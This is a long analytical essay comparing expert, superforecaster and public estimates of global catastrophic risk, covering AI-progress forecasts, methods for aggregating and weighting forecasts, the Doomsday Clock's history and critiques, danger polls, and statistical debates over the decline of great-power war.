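LEAP's forecast for a major AI-driven harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) allows a closer comparison with the Delphi panel's 21.5%. The forecast is a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050. If one happens, the median expert thinks there is a one in four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, which is fairly close to the Delphi figure and at least 16 times LEAP's figure for a catastrophe by 2030.

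The match is still not exact. LEAP's event needs only 50 deaths, so it should be much more likely than one that needs a million, but the Delphi study also counts intangible harms such as the collapse of democratic norms. The published totals don't break down the 21.5% into mass deaths, financial losses and damage to institutions.

Forecasts of natural pandemics show how much the death threshold matters, without any dispute over AI. Six forecasters from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave a combined 22% chance of a natural pandemic killing at least a million people within ten years, or about 2.5% a year. The 2022 superforecasters gave a 1% chance of one killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.013% a year, which is roughly 190 times lower. The groups may have disagreed a little about pandemics, but most of the gap must come from the difference in death tolls.

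Adjusting for the two surveys' different assumptions is harder. The Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario assumes no new safeguards, while LEAP's respondents could take into account that governments might react to early disasters, and some respondents did. LEAP also specified the pace of AI progress, which the Delphi panel had to guess. No formula can correct for these differences, because neither panel answered the other's question.

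The studies also summarize their answers differently. LEAP and the tournament report medians, while the Delphi study reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10.8%. An analyst with access to the individual answers can calculate the same statistic for both panels. To learn how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of experts, researchers would have to ask both panels the same question, with the same threshold, period and assumptions.

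## Deciding whose estimates to trust and how to combine them

Two groups can give very different answers to the same question. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. An analyst must then decide which group to believe or how to combine their estimates. The obvious test is how accurate each group has been on questions that now have answers.

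### The first 38 results

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored participants on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (presumably counting each date within its 59 questions separately). The 38 covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Among them, the best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

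The median forecast was more accurate than one person's forecast by about one standard deviation. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Both rules scored well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule will score well every year until a catastrophe happens, so its score is no reason to think the risk is low.

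Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

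Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

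Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, and this is the most important result for ranking catastrophes. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter. Analysts therefore can't yet use forecasters' records to decide whether 6% or 1% is closer to the truth.

Forecasting skill may still be relevant to catastrophes. When everyone's scores are similar, researchers have little variation to correlate with anything else. More questions resolve in 2030, but even those will provide little evidence about very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 38 independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. The chance that none happens is 68% if the first is right and 96% if the second is, so a quiet period favours the second by only 1.4 to 1. It would take about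 300 such questions to separate them with much confidence, because the chances of no disaster would then be 5% and 74%.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) says forecasters have been shown to be useful only for events with probabilities between about 5% and 95%. *The Probability Conflation* (2023), a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, adds that when harm is heavy-tailed, a small error in estimating the probability can accompany an unlimited error in estimating the harm. For example, someone may be good at predicting whether a pandemic will kill at least a million people but have no idea whether it would kill two million or 200 million.

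### What the AI misses imply

The misses give some support to people who were more worried about AI. Experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. All four AI results depended on how fast AI improved, so together they probably provide little more evidence than one would. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

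Doubts about AI progress also partly explain the low risk estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who found that many others suspected recent progress was hype. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

Sceptics can reply that predicting what AI will be able to do is different from predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe. A forecaster can be wrong about when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that people will keep control of it. Even assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%, and its AI experts put it at 6%.

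The smaller project with 22 participants supports this reply. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. Yet the groups began about 25 percentage points apart on the risk. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the groups expected the best short-term question to close only about one point of that gap.

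But the worried side can draw a better argument from the same project. The sceptics put the chance of an outcome such as extinction, or the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, at 30% over the next 1,000 years, while the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. If AI is developing decades sooner than the sceptics expected, some of the danger they expected after 2100 may come before then. How much depends on whether they thought the danger would follow soon after powerful AI or only much later.

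LEAP's experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. It is therefore reasonable to raise a low estimate several-fold if it assumed slow progress, but not to replace it with the highest estimate available.

Forecasters have raised their estimates of how much AI will matter by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from April and May 2026, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2026, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists.

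Forecasters and AI researchers have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of the year (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), but OpenAI announced in September that AI had solved one.

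Some of the most worried forecasters were also surprised. The AI Futures Project regularly forecasts when AI will automate its own development. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the project's timelines only slightly. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They changed their minds mainly because estimates from the evaluator METR implied that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of that was less than 4%.

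Not every forecast underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%; the best model scored 40.7%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where respondents expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far, so those who underestimated what AI could do were not always wrong about its consequences.

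### Three ways to combine the same answers

An analyst who cannot decide whose estimates to trust can combine them, but the result depends heavily on the formula. If five forecasters put a risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the mean is about 7.3% and the median is 1%.

1. The mean is the sum divided by five, or 7.3%.
2. The median is the middle answer, 1%.
3. For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The result is 0.0163, which converts back to a probability of 0.0163/1.0163, or 1.6%.

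The highest answer contributes 6 of the mean's 7.3 percentage points. Without it, the mean falls to about 1.7%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest forecaster says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the mean stays at 7.3% but the geometric mean drops to 0.4%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

The mean is the right choice when the estimates come from competing models and exactly one of them is true. If five equally plausible theories of AI development imply these five risks, the overall risk is 7.3%. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the mean for this case and the geometric mean of odds for most others, where each forecaster has already weighed all the arguments. The geometric mean did better than the other two methods in the two large tests the essay cites.

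It also handles new evidence consistently. If evidence doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds double too. With the mean, the answer depends on the order. It is 11.8% if the forecasters update before the analyst pools their answers, but 13.6% if the analyst pools first and then updates.

The median is the safest way to combine estimates when some may be careless. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random errors near the ends of the scale push the mean towards 50% but don't change the median. For example, an error can raise a 1% estimate much further than it can lower it. But the median ignores how high the highest estimates are. If the median is 1% and the highest estimate is 30%, raising that estimate to 90% would leave the median at 1%.

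The paper's other reason is that each forecaster holds back because other people know things they don't, so a pooled forecast should move further from 50%. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5, for example, would cut the 1.6% to 0.2%. This adjustment is hard to justify for rare catastrophes because it treats 50% as everyone's starting point. If forecasters started at 0.01% and the evidence moved them up to 1%, combining their separate evidence should raise the figure above 1%.

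The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In the example below, risk A has the five answers already given, and the forecasters' answers for risk B are 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 4%.

| Risk | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with wide disagreement | 7.3% | 1% | 1.6% |
| B, with close agreement | 2.8% | 3% | 2.7% |

A ranks first by the mean, and B ranks first by the other two formulas. Estimates of AI risk often resemble those for A, so a study that reports means will tend to rank AI higher than one that reports medians. Analysts should choose the formula before they see the answers, and publish the individual estimates so that readers can try the other formulas.

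### Errors at the bottom of the scale

No formula for combining estimates can correct an error that most of a panel shares. Discussing the tournament, Karger said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Four problems are especially common.

The response format changed the public's median estimate of extinction risk about 750,000-fold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. One commenter in the online discussion of the results suggested that people mostly see percentages in settings like elections, where chances run from 5% to 95%, and odds in settings like lotteries. Organizers can separate the effect of the format from that of the example probabilities by randomly assigning people to answer in percentages or odds, giving both groups the same examples and comparing the answers.

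People also round their estimates. In a 2004 review of surveys that ask for percentages, the economist Charles Manski observed that respondents mostly answer in steps of five points, and in steps of one point near 0% and 100%. For many people, 1% is therefore the smallest chance they report above zero. If they believe a risk is 0.01%, they must either report 0% or overstate it a hundredfold by reporting 1%. This evidence of a general habit doesn't come from an experiment on catastrophe forecasts, but a cluster of answers at exactly 1% is a warning sign that respondents may have rounded. Organizers can then ask those respondents whether they mean one in 100, one in 1,000 or less, and test them on rare events with known frequencies, such as death by lightning.

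Estimates for the parts of a risk can add up to more than the estimate for the whole. In a 1994 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, students put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When the researchers asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the averages added up to 73%. Naming a cause makes it easier to imagine, so a long list of AI dangers may produce a higher total than one question about AI. To check for this, organizers can ask half the panel for the total and half for the parts, or add up each person's own answers. Either check works only if the categories don't overlap.

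The last problem is choosing the panel. In summer 2022, forecasters on the public site Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe at 30% on a question much like the tournament's, while the superforecasters said 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the site attracts people who already worry about such risks. Panels can also lean toward skepticism, as McCluskey's account of colleagues who dismissed AI progress shows. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise among the experts he dealt with.

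Nobody assigned people to these groups at random, so the comparison is weaker than an experiment. One participant in the discussion of the tournament suggested that recruiting academics from unrelated fields on the same terms would be a better test, since any specialist willing to spend months debating the end of the world may be unusually open to strange ideas. Organizers can also invite everyone on a fixed list and compare those who accept quickly with those who need reminders. But a broad panel can still be inaccurate. The survey that produced the 2054 forecast drew on more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

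### Giving better forecasters more weight

So far, each forecaster has counted equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. Analysts know the answers to these questions, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

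Analysts then score each expert on calibration, which measures how often the truth falls where the expert said it would, and information, which measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. They weight each expert by the product of the two scores, or by zero if calibration is too poor. With ten questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine of the answers. They would contain only four about once in 7,000 tries, so an expert with that result will get a weight close to zero.

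Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 by setting aside some test questions and predicting them from the rest. It beat equal weighting in most of the 33 studies they examined. Forecasting contests also show the value of screening. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems finished 0.26 points per question behind ten professionals, an insignificant gap, while a team of all 274 systems finished 12.08 points behind.

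For catastrophic risks, it is hard to find test questions that resemble the real one. Suppose the two most worried of the five forecasters did best on AI benchmarks and the two least worried did best on climate technology. If the analyst doubles the weight of the two who did best, the same five forecasts of the risk give a geometric mean of odds of 3.0% with AI questions as the test and 0.9% with climate questions, a more than threefold difference.

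AI questions are the more relevant test for a forecast about AI. The Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on them and see what they believe about other topics, but the 2022 results give no reason yet to assume that these people are also better at judging catastrophe. Using AI forecasters doesn't avoid this problem. Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but they have also underestimated AI progress. Until researchers find test questions that predict accuracy on catastrophic risks, analysts should report a weighted figure alongside the equally weighted one and list the test questions so that readers can judge their relevance.

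## Tracking danger over decades with the Doomsday Clock and repeated surveys

To track danger over decades, analysts need a measure repeated over the same period. The best known is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Bulletin in Chicago in 1945. The closer the clock's hands are to midnight, the greater the danger. In January 2026 the Bulletin set them at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. Pollsters have also asked the public whether the world has become more dangerous, but over much shorter periods.

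### Who sets the Clock, and what midnight means

The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Clock for a magazine cover and put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because, she said, "it looked good to my eye". That starting point was not based on any measurement, and every later setting is a move from it.

The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided by himself how to move the clock until he died in 1973. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board then took over. According to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*, the board has 18 members, with backgrounds ranging from diplomacy to nuclear science. It meets twice a year, consults colleagues and a separate Board of Sponsors, and announces the setting in late January. It publishes its reasons for the setting but no formula.

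Midnight originally meant nuclear war. Rachel Bronson, who used to run the Bulletin, has said a "before and after midnight" is much harder to define for climate change. She defends the image because the climate has tipping points from which recovery may be impossible. The Bulletin gives no death toll for midnight, so nobody can match it to a threshold such as the loss of a tenth of humanity.

The table lists the Clock settings that matter most for comparing periods, with the reasons for them from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

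| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet nuclear test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | US and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1960 | 7 minutes | The superpowers avoid direct confrontation; scientists cooperate |
| 1962 | 7 minutes (no change) | Cuban missile crisis in October |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
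| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War; deep cuts in arsenals |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by information warfare |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and a "failure of leadership" on several threats |

The board explained the clock's latest move in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). Three conflicts involving nuclear powers had threatened to escalate during 2025, and New START, the last major treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, was about to expire. Carbon dioxide had reached a record level. Biologists had warned about "mirror life", laboratory-made bacteria with mirror-image molecules that might escape the normal controls on their growth. The board also cited AI's potential to help design pathogens, its growing military use, and the rise of nationalistic autocracies.

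The list mixes hazards, such as nuclear weapons, with risk factors, such as autocracy. AI appears under weapons, biology and disinformation, so the board may have counted it more than once. Some of the evidence concerns harm far below any global threshold, such as the 60,000 or more heat-related deaths in Europe in three of the past four years. These deaths can be evidence of a worsening trend, but the board does not say how much they affected the clock's setting.

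### Whether the series measures one thing

For its first 60 years the Clock was mainly about nuclear weapons. In 2007 the Bulletin added climate change, nuclear energy and technologies such as synthetic biology, according to Hanes on the History Channel's website. But the reasons for the 1980 move had already included resource crises and a trend toward "irrationality" in the conduct of states.

The change in scope matters most for comparisons with 1991. That year the board set the clock to 17 minutes to midnight to reflect the end of the Cold War, and it did not consider climate change, although carbon dioxide was already accumulating. Its 2026 setting of 85 seconds takes climate change into account. Part of the difference therefore comes from counting more dangers, and no one outside the board can work out how much.

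The Bulletin has also changed the unit it uses. It moved the hands by whole minutes until 2017, when it used a half minute, and since 2020 it has announced the time in seconds. The four-minute move in 1949 was 60 times as large as the four-second move in 2026. The 1949 move cut the remaining time by 57%, and the 2026 move cut it by 4.5%. Neither comparison shows how much danger the board thought had been added. The size of a move apparently means little, because when the board moved the hands by one second in 2025, it said that even so small a step should be taken as a sign of extreme danger.

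The settings don't follow the size of arsenals either. The Clock was set at two minutes to midnight in 1953, when the Soviet Union had few nuclear weapons and little ability to deliver them to the United States, and at 12 minutes in 1963, when both countries had far more. The Bulletin can answer that the superpowers had begun to cooperate by then, but the setting is then a judgement about politics as well as weapons.

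### The missile crisis that left no mark

On 24 October 1962, with US and Soviet forces close to fighting over Cuba, the scientist Harrison Brown began writing a guest editorial for the Bulletin on a plane to Washington. He wrote that it might never be published and that "Midnight is upon us." Wargowski (2022), in *Deja Vu and Nuclear Roulette*, notes that the Clock still stood at seven minutes to midnight when the editorial appeared. Its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight. Someone who looked only at the Clock's settings would conclude that the early 1960s were fairly safe.

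The Bulletin says it did not move the Clock during the Cuban Missile Crisis because too little was known at the time about the circumstances or likely outcome. UnHerd's *It's time for the doom-mongers to clock off* (2020), though critical of the Clock, accepts this explanation. The crisis ended too quickly for the Bulletin to respond, and nobody on its staff could have known about the argument on board a Soviet submarine over whether to use its weapons. Rabinowitch also said that he wanted the Clock to reflect basic changes in a continuous danger, not the ups and downs of the power struggle.

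Measuring the background level of danger is reasonable, but it can miss most of the danger in a given year. Suppose, with invented figures, that the background chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and that one short crisis carries a 10% chance. The total for the year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%, but an index of the background level would show 1%.

The Bulletin has not kept to Rabinowitch's rule either. Its reasons for the 2026 setting include fighting between India and Pakistan that ended after 88 hours, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) describes. A short crisis can therefore affect the setting if the board looks back on it in January. The 2026 setting does not reflect the war in Iran that spring or the AI-agent incidents of the summer because it came before them, and the board is not due to announce another until January 2027.

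### The Bulletin's defence and the critics' case

Kennette Benedict, a former executive director of the Bulletin, answered common objections to the Clock in an article reprinted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015). She wrote that the Clock is not a forecasting tool and that the board studies past events and existing trends, including the number of weapons, carbon dioxide levels and what leaders are doing about both. She compared this to a doctor making a diagnosis after looking at test results and talking to the patient.

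Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin, defends the Clock mainly for its reach. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026), she doubts that a plain statement from scientists would get the same attention worldwide. The nuclear policy expert Joseph Cirincione agrees that the symbol works and would be foolish to give up. But he worries that the metric loses its power when the Clock is so close to midnight, and asks what a move from 89 seconds to 75 would mean.

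Describing the Clock as a diagnosis is a good response to people who read 85 seconds to midnight as a probability, but a weaker defence of using it to compare periods. The board makes such comparisons itself. In 2020 it said that the international security situation was more dangerous than it had ever been, even at the height of the Cold War. To support that claim, the board needs to have judged both periods by the same criteria.

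Critics of the Doomsday Clock differ politically. The American Spectator's conservative critique, *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science*, objects that the board treats American missile defence as a source of danger and moves the hands forward regardless of the actual risk. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Death of the Doomsday Clock* (2026) supports arms control but sees no way to combine nuclear weapons, AI, biology and climate change in one measure.

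Critics' most serious charge is that the Clock drifts toward midnight because of how it works. The people who set it also promote it. The Science and Security Board of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* lists setting the hands as its first duty and appearing in public and in the media as its second. An organization that wants leaders to act has little reason to announce that things have improved. Because midnight is a fixed end point, the board also has to use smaller and smaller steps as the hands approach it. With 85 seconds left, it could not repeat the four-minute move of 1949 even if an equally bad event occurred.

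Benedict replied in 2015 that the Bulletin had moved the hands away from midnight almost as often as toward it, and as often under Republican presidents as under Democratic ones. The count was then 8 moves away and 13 toward. But the pattern changed after the Cold War:

| Period | Moves toward midnight | Moves away |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1991 | 7 | 7 |
| 1992–2026 | 12 | 1 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Clock can only move one way. The second row fits the critics' account, but it also fits a world that really has become more dangerous since 1991, an unusually hopeful year. Because the direction of the moves fits both explanations, telling them apart would require applying one set of rules to the whole period.

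### Asking people to compare periods

Polls that ask people to compare the present with a few years earlier tend to find that most think the world has become more dangerous. SBS's *World more dangerous than two years ago* reports a survey of 10,000 people in ten countries for the Global Challenges Foundation, published in July 2018, in which six in ten said the world had become more dangerous in two years. In a more recent British poll, about three quarters said it was more dangerous than five years earlier, according to PoliticsHome's *Three Quarters Say World More Dangerous Than Five Years Ago*.

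Neither poll included a question about the Cold War, and analysts can't combine comparisons over shorter periods to reach back that far, because respondents said whether the danger had risen or fallen but not by how much. Suppose six people think the annual risk of catastrophe has risen from 1.0% to 1.1% and four think it has fallen from 2% to 1%. A majority would say the world has become more dangerous, even though the group's average estimate has fallen from 1.4% to 1.06%.

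Other polls repeatedly ask the same question about the future. Politis' *Politico Poll* reports that Public First surveyed 2,000 people in each of five Western countries for Politico between 6 and 9 February 2026. According to figures from the Russian state news agency TASS, the share who expected a world war within five years rose between 2025 and 2026 from 38% to 46% in the United States and from 30% to 43% in Britain. If the earlier samples were as large, these rises are well beyond sampling error. But Polskie Radio (2026) describes respondents as considering such a war "likely", while TASS writes "possible". Someone who put the chance at 5% could call a war possible but not likely, so the figures are hard to interpret without the exact wording of the question.

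The most useful of these repeated surveys comes from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, because it asks people how safe they feel now instead of asking them to recall how safe they felt in the past. *Feelings of safety* (Lyons-Jones, 2026) reports that 92% of Australians felt safe or very safe in the world in 2010 and 47% in 2026. The previous low was 50% in 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The fall since 2010 is too large to be noise, but it is a fall in how safe people feel, and a pandemic, a war and doubts about an ally can all produce the same answer.

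Direct comparisons with the Cold War would face worse problems:

- **Known outcomes.** Everyone now knows that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, while Brown did not know in October 1962 whether his readers would be alive. Survivorship bias makes a danger look smaller once people have come through it.
- **Memory.** Someone who was 18 during the missile crisis is now about 82, so most respondents would have to rely on films, lessons and other people's accounts. Even specialists misremember. The critic at Lawyers, Guns & Money recalls that the Clock came closest to midnight during the missile crisis, when in fact it did not move.
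- **Current news.** The 2026 Democracy Perception Index questioned 94,146 people in 98 countries between 19 March and 21 April, while US and Israeli forces were active in Iran, as Aris (2026), in *A world more afraid*, notes. Fear of attack measured in those weeks may not last.

The first and third problems both make the present look worse. Memory can make it look better or worse. The missile crisis, for example, is famous enough to make the whole Cold War seem like one long emergency. Experts face these problems too, and Bronson, then head of the Bulletin, acknowledged in The Brussels Times' *'Real and palpable fear'* that it is difficult to compare the degree of danger in 1962 with that of the present.

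Researchers can avoid some of this by comparing answers people gave at the time. If pollsters today repeated a 1983 poll question about the chance of nuclear war within ten years, with the same wording, comparing the two sets of answers would be better evidence than asking people now how dangerous 1983 was.

### How to test a danger index

An index needs a fixed definition to compare periods. It should state what counts as a catastrophe, over what horizon, and whether the number describes the background level of risk or includes short crises. The Doomsday Clock lacks such a definition because no threshold is set for midnight and the Clock's scope has grown. The Lowy question is worded consistently but does not define the danger.

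The index should also come with a separate score for each component. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists publishes long explanations for each area, such as *Disruptive technologies* (2026), but no scores. Readers cannot tell whether the end of New START accounted for one of the four seconds the clock moved in 2026 or all of them. Separate scores would also let someone who cares only about nuclear war ignore the other components.

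When the rules change, the publisher should rescore past years under the new ones. This invented example shows annual chances of a global catastrophe, added together because they are small.

| Component | 1991 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Pandemics | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI | 0% | 0.2% |
| Total | 0.4% | 1.2% |

An index that counted only nuclear war in 1991 and every risk in 2026 would rise sixfold, from 0.2% to 1.2%. Applying the 2026 rules to both years reduces the rise to threefold. AI adds nothing to the 1991 total but belongs in the 2026 total, because the danger it adds is new. Climate change adds nothing to the increase once it is counted in both years.

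Rescoring reintroduces hindsight, because the scorers know how each year ended. They could score each year twice, once using only what assessors could have known at the time and once using what has since emerged from archives. The two scores for 1962 would differ greatly, because only the second would include the submarine incident.

The last test is whether high scores come before bad events. No global catastrophe has occurred since 1947, so analysts have to use precursors such as nuclear alerts, fighting between nuclear-armed states and serious laboratory accidents. The Clock has a mixed record. The Bulletin moved the hands back five minutes in 1960, two years before the Cuban missile crisis. It moved them to three minutes to midnight in 1984, but in 1987 the superpowers signed the first treaty to ban a whole category of nuclear weapons.

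Benedict would object to the second example, because she credits leaders who heeded warnings with preventing a catastrophe. If she is right, a successful warning looks the same as a false alarm, because no catastrophe follows either one. Testers can partly avoid this problem by comparing scores with events in the next few months, before new treaties could take effect. But the Clock has moved only 27 times in 79 years, so even a fair test would have little data.

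## Comparing today's great-power danger with 1914, the 1930s and the Cold War

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945, either because the risk has fallen or because the world has been lucky. To judge which, an analyst first needs to know how often such wars used to happen.

If the annual chance of war was 2%, or one war every 50 years on average, the chance of 81 years without one is 0.98^81, or about 20%. If it was 4%, or one war every 25 years, the chance is 0.96^81, or about 4%. Researchers usually treat a result below 5% as evidence of a real change, so the 81 years meet that threshold at the 4% rate but not at 2%.

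The earlier rate depends on which wars the analyst counts between 1815 and 1945.

| Wars counted | Average interval | Chance of none in 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| The two world wars | 65 years | 28% |
| The world wars, the Crimean War, the European wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, and the Russo-Japanese War | 19 years | 1% |

The Korean War raises the same problem. Chinese and American troops fought each other from 1950 to 1953, so if China was already a great power, the period without a great-power war has lasted only 73 years. If such wars happen once every 25 years on average, the chance of a gap that long is 5.1%, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

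Analysts should also consider how likely the peace would be if the risk were lower. If the rate had dropped to one war every 200 years, the chance of 81 years without one would be 67%. Someone who initially thought that rate and one war every 50 years were equally likely should now be about 77% confident in the lower rate. If the alternative was one war every 25 years, they should be 95% confident.

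These calculations make the case for a decline look stronger than it is, because the count starts just after the worst war on record. Survivorship bias has the same effect, since a nuclear war might have left nobody to do the counting. Long peaces have ended before. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel cite the historian Azar Gat's point that the nineteenth century had two substantial ones. The second, between Europe's great powers, lasted 43 years and ended in 1914.

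### The debate over the decline of war

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that many kinds of violence had declined, including war between great powers. *Fooled by Belligerence*, his reply to the statistician Nassim Taleb, gives several reasons to doubt that the peace since 1945 was luck. Wars between developed states fell almost to zero, and territorial conquest nearly disappeared. Governments cut conscription, spent a smaller share of national income on their armed forces, and stopped planning for war with one another. Scholars had noticed many of these changes decades earlier, so they did not invent the changes to explain a lucky run.

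This evidence is useful because it does not depend on counting very rare events. But Russia has since tried to annex large parts of Ukraine, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that European governments are debating nuclear deterrents that don't rely on the United States. If the earlier trends were a sign that risk was falling, these reversals are a sign that it has risen again.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, used a much longer record, covering 565 conflicts over 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average, but the gaps varied enormously. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of seeing none in 60 years is about 52%. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that six decades without one can't show that the risk has fallen, though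 they concede that the data don't rule out a fall.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset ran the most cited test. He used the Correlates of War database, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003.

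Clauset then simulated histories in which the odds of a large war never changed, keeping the year each war began and drawing its size at random from the whole record. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, reports that 62% of these histories included a stretch at least as long and as quiet as the postwar one. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, estimates that the postwar pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

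The test is lenient because it counts a quiet stretch anywhere in the 181 years. A stricter test would cover only 1940 to 2003. At the earlier rate of one large war every 6.2 years, that period should have had about ten, and the chance of five or fewer is roughly 5%. But this version is too strict, since researchers picked the starting date after seeing where the quiet began. The record is therefore consistent with a moderate decline. Clauset accepts this and argues only that the change cannot have been dramatic. If there was no change, the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century.

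The political scientist Bear Braumoeller tested the frequency and deadliness of war separately in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured frequency as the number of conflicts states start divided by their opportunities to fight. *Is War Disappearing?*, a textbook chapter on his method, explains that raw counts mislead because the number of countries changes. Fifty countries make 1,225 possible pairs, and 200 make 19,900. Most pairs are too far apart or too weak to reach each other, so the analyst has to estimate which ones could fight.

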